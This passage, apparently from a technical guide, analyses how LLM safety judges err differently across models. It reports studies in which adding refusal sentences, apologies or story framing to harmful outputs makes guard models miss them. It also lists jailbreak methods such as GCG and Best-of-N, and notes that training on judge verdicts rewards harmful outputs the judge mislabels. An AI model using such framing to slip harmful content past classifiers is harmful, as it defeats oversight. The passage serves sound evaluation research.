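The judge's errors are differential even though its sensitivity on each style is the same for both models. With two styles, the gap in sensitivity between the models is the difference in their apology rates multiplied by the drop in sensitivity that an apology causes, here 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175. A judge that misses far more harmful outputs when they contain an apology would therefore do little to distort a comparison of two models that apologize equally often.

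With these sensitivities, the flagged difference in the running example would be 1.07 points instead of 0.88. After experts review the flags, A would look 2.5 times as harmful as B instead of 2 times. If A were the model that apologized more, the flagged difference would be about 0.55 points, and A would look 1.6 times as harmful as B after review.

A model's false-positive rate is likewise an average over its harmless outputs, and because harm is rare, much smaller style effects matter. Suppose a judge with Se 0.90 wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless outputs and 5% of those that lecture the user about danger. If 10% of A's harmless outputs and 60% of B's contain such a lecture, the false-positive rate is 1.4% on A and 3.4% on B. The judge then flags A 1.09 points less often than B, although A's true harm rate is higher.

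An evaluator can count each model's apologies without reference labels, but the count may be misleading. The judge's sensitivity depends on how often a model apologizes in its harmful outputs, and a model that apologizes whenever it refuses may rarely apologize when it complies.

### How much an apology changes the verdict

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The study used 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. For each pair, three people labeled which response was safer.

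The researchers then altered outputs without changing how harmful they were. They added an opening apology, a fake source or a closing offer of further help, or had a model rewrite the output at greater length with the same meaning. They also swapped the order of the two outputs. They ran two tests:

- **Near-identical pairs.** The judge compares an output with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses.
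- **Model win rates.** The judge compares outputs from two different models, before and after the researchers alter all of one model's outputs. The score is the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Apology: near-identical pairs | Apology: win rate | Longer wording: near-identical pairs | Longer wording: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
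| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The largest apology effect is 98% in the abstract and 97% in the table. Effects on win rates were much smaller. The apology is the only difference in a near-identical pair, so even a slight preference for it can decide every comparison, whereas outputs from two models usually differ in content too. The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation, but it adds an apology to all of a model's outputs. The shift would probably be smaller for two real models that differ less in how often they apologize.

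Longer wording barely changed win rates, although judges are usually thought to favor long answers. In near-identical pairs, seven of the 11 judges preferred the shorter copy. Swapping the order of the two answers changed win rates by up to 29 points, but this effect cannot occur when a judge labels one output at a time.

The judges agreed with the human labels in 62% to 71% of cases, but those that agreed more often were not reliably less affected by artifacts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that this can happen because, if 80% of the safe outputs in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can score well by relying on the apology. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases offset each other, reduced the effects of apologies and order but did not remove them.

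These tests measured preferences between outputs, so their results cannot go directly into the formula for sensitivity. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on single outputs, adding fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. The table shows the results for harmful replies that had a short refusal added in front but were otherwise unchanged.

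| Judge | Harmful replies caught before but missed with the added refusal | Replies on which the judge disagreed with itself when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The effect is large in some judges and undetectable in others, so evaluators have to test the specific judge they use. Because the added text contained more than the refusal, the experiment cannot show which part caused the misses.

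With the same refusal added to every reply, GPT-4o mini missed 39% of the replies it had previously caught from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama-2-7B, but only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Equal apology rates therefore do not guarantee equal sensitivity. The kind of harm may explain part of the gap, since none of the new misses involved malware.

Training data is a likely cause. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models (classifiers that detect harmful content). Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard model trained on this data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless.

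Feng and colleagues added three refusal sentences, one at a time, to the start of 282 harmful responses. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one sentence changed the verdict of WildGuard, which was trained on this dataset, from harmful to unharmful. Control sentences did so for only 0.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses had rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates with the control sentences. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

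### Tone and format

Ordinary differences in tone also affect how much harm a judge misses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. When people labelled the rewritten responses, their labels matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The table shows each judge's miss rate.

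| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage comes from 50 harmful responses, so a single response changes it by two points. The story format had a much larger effect on three of the four judges. If 60% of B's harmful outputs and 10% of A's were stories, and the rest were in the original style, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity would be 12 points lower on B than on A.

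### Why length matters more in judging quality

Length bias is a well-known problem when judges assess general quality. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's, introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024. These rates estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Some later judges still favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter answer by 12 points. When the shorter answer was cut off partway instead, each judge chose the complete one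 at least 88% of the time.

One reason for the contrast with safety judging may be that length is a sign of quality but not of safety. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which collected human preferences in seven languages, annotators favored the longer answer 67.8% of the time on overall quality but only 51.0% on safety, counting ties as half. A model trained on human preferences is therefore more likely to associate length with quality than with safety. Safety judgments also depend on whether an answer contains particular content, which padding doesn't change.

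Study design also matters. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the meaning fixed, whereas in many quality comparisons the longer answer also says more. But design cannot be the whole explanation, because three judges preferred Soumik's padded answers even though the padding was meant to add nothing of value.

PRIMEAPE also gives a reason to consider length in safety judging. All 12 of its judges favored longer answers on safety more than the annotators did, at an average of 57.2% versus 51.0%. The gap was 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 15.6 for Qwen2.5 72B. However, most of the prompts were ordinary, and annotators rated 94.6% of the pairs as ties on safety, so there was usually no real difference in harm for the judges to find. Mikhailov and colleagues also did not separate the effect of length from that of content.

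Output length can affect a judge's accuracy even when the judge doesn't prefer longer outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer on three of six datasets, but no single pattern held across all six. The tasks did not involve harm, but if accuracy also fell with length in harm labeling, a judge could make more errors on the model with longer outputs.

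### Three ways of refusing

**Flat refusals.** AI judges seldom mistake a flat refusal for a harmful output. When Zhou and colleagues added text that made refusals sound dangerous, no AI judge changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts. Even so, a net rise of 0.9 points on B alone would hide its difference from A. Less capable methods make more mistakes. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two methods on 50 hand-labeled responses and found that a search for refusal phrases recognized 36% of refusals, while a guard model recognized 84%. An evaluator who counted every unrecognized refusal as harmful would overstate harm, especially for a model that refuses in unusual words.

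When a harmful answer includes a warning, a judge's more common error is to miss the harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted step-by-step instructions for an unauthorized deepfake advertisement because the answer ended with a short discussion of ethics. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an opening reflection on ethics made GPT-4o mini miss 4.8% of the harmful replies it had caught before, but a closing warning made Llama Guard 4 catch 16 replies it had missed, without missing any it had caught before. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges from different families gave similar measurements of needless refusals but substantially different measurements of harmful compliance.

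A model may stay on topic but omit the dangerous details that would make its answer usable. Judges that look for an explicit refusal will tend to count such answers as compliance, although the evidence for this is indirect. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge often failed to recognize implicit refusals, so the researchers instead asked it whether the output was toxic or biased.

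The reference label for an answer that withholds details or adds a disclaimer depends on the written policy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer without the actionable details as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. Judges can also apply policies that differ from the written one. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges assessed answers to requests such as financial advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A comparison between a model that refuses these requests and one that answers cautiously would therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

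### Rewriting the outputs or the rubric

One remedy is to rewrite every output in the same style before judging it. Eiras and colleagues' results offer some support, since the human labels barely changed and bullet points moved each judge's miss rate by no more than two points. But Eiras and colleagues did not test whether rewriting makes a judge's errors equal across models. It may not, since Zhou and colleagues' identical refusal caused far more misses on some models' replies than on others'.

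The rewriting model may also soften harmful content or refuse to reproduce it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had to write variations of violent and criminal requests by hand because GPT-4o mini refused several of them. Softening A's outputs more than B's would create a new differential error. An evaluator can check for this by having people label a sample of each model's outputs before and after rewriting.

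Changing the judge's instructions is simpler. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a shorter prompt that told it to grade only whether a reply contained specific, actionable harmful content. The rate of new misses when a refusal was added fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already told the judge to ignore tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, so including the right rule was not enough. They tested only one judge model in this comparison.

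Other papers use similar rubrics. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts partial help as harmful if someone could act on it, even if it comes with a disclaimer. It checks this rubric against 624 labeled responses. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures refusals of requests to shift power, instructs its judge to grade content and not tone. On 60 transcripts, the judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But the sample had only ten transcripts from each of six models, far too few to show whether the judge's errors differed between models.

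A new rubric may not help with a guard model that has a fixed input format. Feng and colleagues instead switched off 0.7% to 8.6% of the internal components they examined in seven guards. The average share of harmful responses that a refusal sentence could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognized genuine refusals about as well as before.

### When adjusting for length removes real harm

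An evaluator can match outputs by length, or use a regression to estimate how much the models would differ if their outputs were equally long. This makes sense in quality judging when the extra length is padding, but in safety judging it can remove from the comparison the harm that the evaluator wants to measure.

Suppose the judge makes no errors, and long outputs are harmful more often than short ones.

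| | Share that is harmful | Share of A's outputs | Share of B's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outputs | 0.5% | 40% | 80% |
| Long outputs | 3.0% | 60% | 20% |
| True harm rate | | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Among outputs of the same length, the two models are equally harmful, so a length-matched comparison would show no difference, even though model A produces harmful outputs twice as often overall.

Refusals are usually short and complete instructions take more space, so matching answers on length partly matches them on whether the model refused, which is much of what the test is meant to measure. Adjusting for length can also distort severity scores. Two answers can both count as harmful, but the longer one may give more usable detail, and the adjustment would discount that extra harm.

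The evaluator should instead adjust for the effect of length on the judge's errors, which requires reference labels on short and long outputs from each model. If the judge's error rates are the same at every length, length isn't distorting the comparison. If they differ, the evaluator can correct each model's flagged rate within each length band, then average the corrected rates, weighted by that model's own mix of lengths. In the example above, this would preserve the true rates of 2% and 1%.

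## Models that fail in different ways

Two models can differ in the kinds of harm they produce as well as in how they word their outputs. Blatant harm is easier to recognize than subtle harm, so a judge tends to have higher sensitivity on a model that fails blatantly.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how severe and how typical the cases are. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described the effect in 1978, observing that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, 2016).

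*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect for a urine dipstick test in 366 adults whom clinicians were checking for a urinary tract infection, using laboratory cultures as the reference. Before the test, the clinicians estimated each patient's chance of infection from the symptoms. The dipstick caught 92% of infections among the 107 patients with an estimated chance above 50%, who had many of the typical symptoms, but only 56% among the other 259.

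Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests mostly misclassify people near the dividing line. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. The test had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 in one population, and a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.99 in the other, which had fewer people near the line.

When a disease becomes more common, the kinds of cases often change too, which can change a test's sensitivity and specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for every one-point rise in prevalence. Two models with different harm rates may therefore also differ in how hard their outputs are to judge.

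Many researchers call this "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller, in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?* (2002), prefer "spectrum effect", because variation between subgroups biases a result only if the analysis ignores it.

### Explicit and subtle harms

Consider a judge that catches 95% of explicit harms, such as step-by-step instructions for a weapon, and 50% of subtle ones, such as slanted health advice. If 80% of model A's harmful outputs and 20% of model B's are explicit, then

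Se on A = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

Se on B = 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59.

As with differences in style, the judge's errors are differential even though it treats each kind of harm the same way in both models. The table shows the running example with these figures and a false-positive rate of 2% on both models.

| | Flagged difference | Ratio of A to B after expert review of flags |
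|---|---|---|
| Se 0.90 on both models | +0.88 points | 2.0 |
| A mostly explicit, B mostly subtle | +1.11 points | 2.9 |
| A mostly subtle, B mostly explicit | +0.30 points | 1.4 |

Some evidence suggests that real models differ in this way. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. When these models failed, their outputs tended to be less severe and less actionable. But an AI grader assigned the severity levels, so judge error could have affected this finding too.

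Judges miss subtle harm more often than obvious harm. Hu and colleagues had two language models sort the errors of their GPT-5 grader by cause. Of the 76 harms the grader missed, 63 were in responses framed as education or explanation. *AICompanionBench* (2026) found that judges struggled with implicit categories of harm in conversations with AI companions.

### Harmless outputs that look alarming

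Specificity varies in the same way. A refusal that says nothing about the topic is easy to pass, but an accurate answer about how a poison affects the body may look dangerous. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless outputs and 10% of alarming-looking ones, which make up 5% of A's harmless outputs and 25% of B's:

f on A = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.45%

f on B = 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 3.25%.

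The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models and flags 3.2% of A's outputs and 4.1% of B's, so B looks worse even though it is safer. In the same way, a model that answers sensitive questions carefully could look more harmful than one that refuses them.

Alarming words caused 143 of the 233 false positives in Hu and colleagues' data. The grader wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless responses for violence but less than 4% for self-harm. On similar material in *AICompanionBench*, the false-positive rates of 20 judge setups ranged from 3% to 90%.

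False positives of this kind can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a safety method. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making models that process audio refuse harmful requests. Compared with human labels on 500 responses, its judge missed only 3 of the 186 harmful ones but flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones because of their topic. The paper concludes that its measured safety improvement is, if anything, an underestimate. This doesn't follow unless the judge's error rates are similar with and without the method. If the method replaced harmless discussions of dangerous topics with brief refusals, false positives would fall, and the measured improvement could be too large.

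### The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how judges perform when the model, the attack and the kind of harm all vary. The researchers took 100 of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set and put them to four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five methods:

- **Direct prompting** sends the request unchanged and samples several answers.
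- **PAIR** has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- **GCG** adds a string of text optimized to make the model comply.
- **GCG-REINFORCE** also uses a judge's verdicts to optimize that string.
- **Best-of-N** tries many randomly altered copies of the request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful.

A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every output, and people labeled only outputs that it had flagged. They used a five-level scale from clear refusal to full compliance and counted outputs at level 3 (partial compliance) or above as harmful. The scale measured compliance, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 outputs, and paid annotators who had passed a short quiz labeled 4,272. A check of 90 annotator assignments found 95% agreement on whether outputs were harmful.

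The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the comparison by model and attack, they used a subset of 2,746 outputs in which half the outputs from every combination of model and attack were harmful. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%, which random guessing would achieve.

The same judge was more accurate on some models' outputs than on others. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% accurate on Gemma 3 27B's. Averaged over judges and attacks, the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also varied between categories of harm, such as cybercrime and misinformation, and between individual requests.

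Changing a judge's threshold for flagging outputs would not have solved the problem. JailJudge gives each output a score, and the researchers checked how often a harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than a harmless one. This happened between 48% of the time (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 64% (for GCG), while chance would give 50%. Agreement between judges did not reliably indicate accuracy either, since on several requests the judges nearly all agreed and were mostly wrong.

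Some of the paper's counts conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also mentions "four attack methods" in one place, although it lists five. More importantly, it describes 1,437 outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), which reverses the percentages. The paper also reports that the number of outputs falls from level 1 to level 5, so the two harmless levels must contain at least 40% of the outputs, and the harmful share must be 22% rather than 78%. StrongREJECT's precision in this sample was therefore only about 22%.

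### What the accuracy figures measure

Half of the outputs in the subset are harmful, so accuracy there equals balanced accuracy, and Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The HarmBench classifier's J under direct prompting was therefore −0.10 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.16 on Gemma 3 27B. A judge with those values on all outputs would be useless for comparing the two models.

But these values apply only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most harmless outputs are plain refusals that any judge would label harmless, and the audit left them out. For example, if StrongREJECT flags 500 of 10,000 harmless outputs, and a second judge wrongly flags 250 of those 500 and 50 of the other 9,500, the second judge's false-positive rate is 50% in the audit but 3% overall. The audit also left out harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so it cannot be used to estimate any judge's overall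 sensitivity.

Other tests of the HarmBench classifier show that its results depend heavily on the outputs it judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested it on 596 human-labeled outputs, and the data from Wan and colleagues described earlier provide a second set of results.

| Outputs tested | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 0.97 | about 16% | 90% |
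| Wan and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.6% | 97% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, direct prompting on two models | not measured over all outputs | not measured over all outputs | 45% and 58% |

These studies used different models, attacks and labeling rules, so selection does not explain the whole gap. Still, the "coin flip" in the title applies to judges rechecking flagged outputs, not labeling everything a model writes. The audit also can't establish how much a judge's overall error rates differ between models, because StrongREJECT may have filtered each model's outputs differently.

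### Attack rankings after correction for precision

The audit gives better evidence about false positives among StrongREJECT's flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate (the share of requests with at least one flagged output) by the judge's precision for that attack. On Gemma 3 1B, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

In a constructed example, a judge flags one attack on 90% of requests with 20% precision and another on 50% with 60% precision. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%, which reverses the order of the two attacks. A comparison of two models could reverse in the same way, so the evaluator needs to know the judge's precision on each model.

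Like expert review of flags, the correction cannot recover harms that the judge missed, so the corrected ranking can still be wrong if sensitivity differs between attacks. The correction can also lower a harm rate too much when a request has several flagged outputs. If each of five flagged outputs independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 67%. Best-of-N might therefore not rank last if the researchers counted several flagged outputs per request.

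### A benchmark of easier requests

The researchers also released ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% (the paper's text) or 53% (a figure caption). Accuracy on new outputs would probably be somewhat lower, because selecting for high accuracy also favors requests on which the judges were lucky. JudgeStressTest, a companion dataset for testing new judges, contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right.

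Dropping hard cases is a well-known way to make a test look more accurate. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* removed 241 borderline blood samples from a set of 856 to show how spectrum bias affects measured accuracy.

ReliableBench makes the judge's labels more trustworthy, but it no longer compares the models on the full test. Suppose half of a test's requests are easy to judge. Model A is harmful on 1% of the easy requests and 3% of the hard ones, while model B is harmful on 1% of both. A's harm rate on the full test is 2%, twice B's, but even a perfect judge would find no difference between them on the easy half.

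### Standardizing by kind of harm

An evaluator can instead keep the hard cases and account for them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they borrow a test's error rates from another study. In *Leveraging External Validation Data*, Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024) show that the rates do not carry over directly if they depend on a characteristic that is more common in one study than in the other. One of their remedies is standardization, estimating the error rates separately for each level of the characteristic and then averaging them, weighted by how common each level is in the new study.

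For AI judges, the characteristic is the kind of output, and the averages work as in the examples of explicit harms and alarming-looking outputs above. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge's behavior depends only on the true label and is the same in the validation data as in the test data. This assumption allows the two sets to contain different shares of harmful outputs, but it can fail if the kinds of harm differ. Standardization requires only that the judge's behavior stay the same within each kind of output.

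The evaluator doesn't know the mix of a model's harmful outputs in advance, and the flagged outputs overrepresent explicit harms because the judge catches a larger share of them. The evaluator can correct for this by having experts check the flags, sorting the confirmed harms by kind, and dividing each count by the judge's sensitivity for that kind. The table shows expected counts for 10,000 outputs from each model.

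| | A: explicit | A: subtle | B: explicit | B: subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful outputs | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged and confirmed | 152 | 20 | 19 | 40 |
| Sensitivity on this kind | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Confirmed count divided by sensitivity | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Before the division, A has 172 confirmed harms and B has 59, a ratio of 2.9. Afterwards, they have 200 and 100, and the ratio is 2 again. Dividing both counts by the judge's overall sensitivity of 0.77 would give 223 and 77, leaving the ratio at 2.9.

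The false-positive rate is easier to standardize because nearly all outputs are harmless, so experts can find each model's mix by sorting a random sample of its harmless outputs by kind. Standardizing it is also the more important half of the correction when harm is rare and nobody reviews the flagged outputs.

### When standardization fails

Standardization works only if the evaluator has identified the kinds of harm that the judge detects at different rates. Suppose the evaluator sorts harms by topic, but the judge's sensitivity depends on how explicit the harm is. If A's harms are 80% explicit and B's 20% explicit within every topic, and A has twice as many harms in each, the judge's pooled sensitivity is 0.77 for every topic. Standardizing by topic would leave the ratio at 2.9.

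Every kind of output must also appear in the validation data, a condition that Zhong, Dai and colleagues state in *Generalizing and Transporting Diagnostic Test Performance to a Target Population* (2023). If a new model hides harmful content inside code and no validation example does so, the evaluator has no estimate of the judge's sensitivity for those outputs.

Even when harms are divided into the right kinds, there may be too few expert labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity to each kind. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.50 to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 harmful outputs of that kind. Subtle harms make up 0.6% of the two models' combined outputs in the running example, so experts would have to read about 16,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many. Dividing harms into finer kinds increases the number of labels needed.

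Zhong and colleagues, who work for the cancer-testing company GRAIL, simulated a cancer test whose sensitivity rose with the disease's stage. They reweighted its results from one group of people to match another. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the reweighted sensitivity was within one point of the directly measured sensitivity. But in a single simulation the two typically differed by 7 to 8 points, even though the original studies had roughly 90 to 250 cancer cases.

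Finally, the judge may treat the same kind of harm differently depending on which model produced it, for instance because one model adds an apology or because one model is also the judge. To check for this, the evaluator needs enough labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity to each kind of harm separately for each model. If the estimates for explicit harms clearly differ between models A and B, the evaluator should not pool them.

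## Comparing a model before and after safety training

Safety training changes what a model writes, so it can also change how accurately a judge labels the outputs. This can happen even if the developer uses the same prompts, judge weights and judge instructions before and after training. Training may make the model apologize more, state harmful content less openly or produce different kinds of harm. If the judge's verdicts also served as the reward, training favors any output the judge labels harmless, including harmful outputs it mislabels.

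### Three misleading results

The table shows three constructed cases, with each quantity before and after training. The harm rates are higher than in the running example, as they would be on prompts chosen to provoke harm.

| | True harm rate | Se | f | Flagged rate | True change in harm | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gain | 8% → 4% | 0.90 → 0.50 | 2% → 1% | 9.04% → 2.96% | −50% | −67% |
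| False gain | 8% → 8% | 0.90 → 0.60 | 2% → 2% | 9.04% → 6.64% | none | −27% |
| Hidden gain | 8% → 5% | 0.60 → 0.95 | 2% → 2% | 6.64% → 6.65% | −38% | almost none |

In the first case, the flagged rate falls from 0.90 × 8% + 0.02 × 92% = 9.04% to 0.50 × 4% + 0.01 × 96% = 2.96%. By Li's formula, only 1.96 percentage points of that 6.08-point fall come from the reduction in harm. The judge's lower sensitivity accounts for 3.20 points and its lower false-alarm rate for 0.92.

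The second case could arise if training taught the model to add disclaimers to its harmful answers without withholding anything. In the third, the model gives harmful answers less often but no longer adds the disclaimers that caused the judge to miss them. The judge now catches nearly all the harmful answers, so the developer sees no improvement.

Having experts confirm the flags makes the first two results worse, because it removes the false alarms but not the misses. The confirmed rate would fall by 72% in the first case (from 7.2% to 2.0%) and by a third in the second.

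### Finasteride and high-grade prostate cancer

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial had the same problem. It randomly assigned 18,882 men aged 55 or over to take a placebo or finasteride for seven years. Finasteride is a hormone-blocking drug that shrinks the prostate. Doctors recommended a biopsy if a man had an abnormal rectal examination or a high blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and offered one to all the remaining men at the end.

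In the first results, published in 2003, 18.4% of the evaluated men on finasteride had cancer, against 24.4% of those on placebo. But high-grade cancers, the more dangerous kind, appeared in 6.4% of the finasteride group and 5.1% of the placebo group, a relative increase of 27%. The trial counted a tumor as high-grade if pathologists scored it 7 to 10 on the Gleason scale. Concern about this risk "all but eliminated" the drug's use for prevention, according to *Long-Term Survival of Participants in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial* (Thompson, Goodman and colleagues, 2013).

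Finasteride had also made cancer easier to find. A biopsy takes a few thin cores of tissue, usually six in this trial, so it is more likely to hit a high-grade tumor in a smaller prostate. *Finasteride and High-Grade Prostate Cancer in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial* (Lucia, Epstein and colleagues, 2007) studied men who later had their prostates removed, which let pathologists examine much more of the gland. The earlier biopsies had identified 69.7% of the high-grade cancers in the finasteride group and 50.5% in the placebo group. The drug also improved the PSA test and the rectal examination. *Finasteride improves the sensitivity of digital rectal examination for prostate cancer detection* (Coltman, Goodman and colleagues, 2007) put the examination's sensitivity at 21.3% on finasteride and 16.7% on placebo, with similar specificity.

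The pathologist who graded the biopsies did not know which men had taken the drug, but this blinding could not prevent the bias because the drug had changed the prostates being sampled. For the same reason, hiding from an AI judge which checkpoint (saved version of the model) wrote an output does not prevent bias if training has changed the outputs.

Lucia and colleagues also tested whether finasteride made tumors look more dangerous than they were. In biopsies with Gleason scores of 8 to 10, they found tissue changes severe enough to affect grading in about a third of each group, and no feature they examined could distinguish the groups. The main problem therefore seemed to be in how tumors were detected rather than in how they looked.

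### Adjusting the trial's results

In *Finasteride Does Not Increase the Risk of High-grade Prostate Cancer*, Redman, Tangen and colleagues tried to estimate the true rates in two steps. They first estimated what biopsies would have found if every man had been evaluated, giving more weight to evaluated men who resembled those with no result. They then used the grades found at surgery in 500 of the 2,017 men with cancer to estimate how many of the detected cancers were truly high-grade. Their observed rates differ slightly from the original ones because they used a later dataset.

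| High-grade cancer | Placebo | Finasteride | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed at biopsy | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.21 (1.02–1.42) |
| Estimated for biopsies of all men | 4.2% | 4.8% | 1.14 (0.96–1.35) |
| Estimated from grades at surgery | 8.2% | 6.0% | 0.73 (0.56–0.96) |

The second step reverses the result. It nearly doubles the placebo rate but raises the finasteride rate by only a quarter, because biopsies had missed more high-grade disease in the placebo group.

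Redman and colleagues also calculated how large a gap in sensitivity would by itself explain the excess, assuming that biopsies never gave false positives. With sensitivities of 70% on placebo and 80% on finasteride, a true rate of 6.0% in both groups would produce the estimated biopsy rates of 4.2% and 4.8%.

These adjustments did not convince everyone. The men who had surgery were younger than the other men with cancer and had higher PSA levels, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model accounts for those differences. In *A tale of two trials*, Lacy and Kyprianou (2014) note that the trial's original analysis left out more than 40% of the men in each group, although they find the case for detection bias persuasive. In *5-α reductase inhibitors and prostate cancer prevention*, Hamilton and Freedland (2011) note that cancers with Gleason scores of 8 or more remained 25% more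 common on finasteride even after the trial group's adjustment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reanalyzed the data and concluded that detection bias could not fully explain the increase. Its advisers voted 17 to 0, with one abstention, against a more favorable label for finasteride. In its safety announcement, the FDA (2011) warned that 1.8% of men on finasteride had cancers with Gleason scores of 8 to 10, compared with 1.1% on placebo. A trial of dutasteride, a similar drug, had found a similar pattern.

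### Deaths as an independent check

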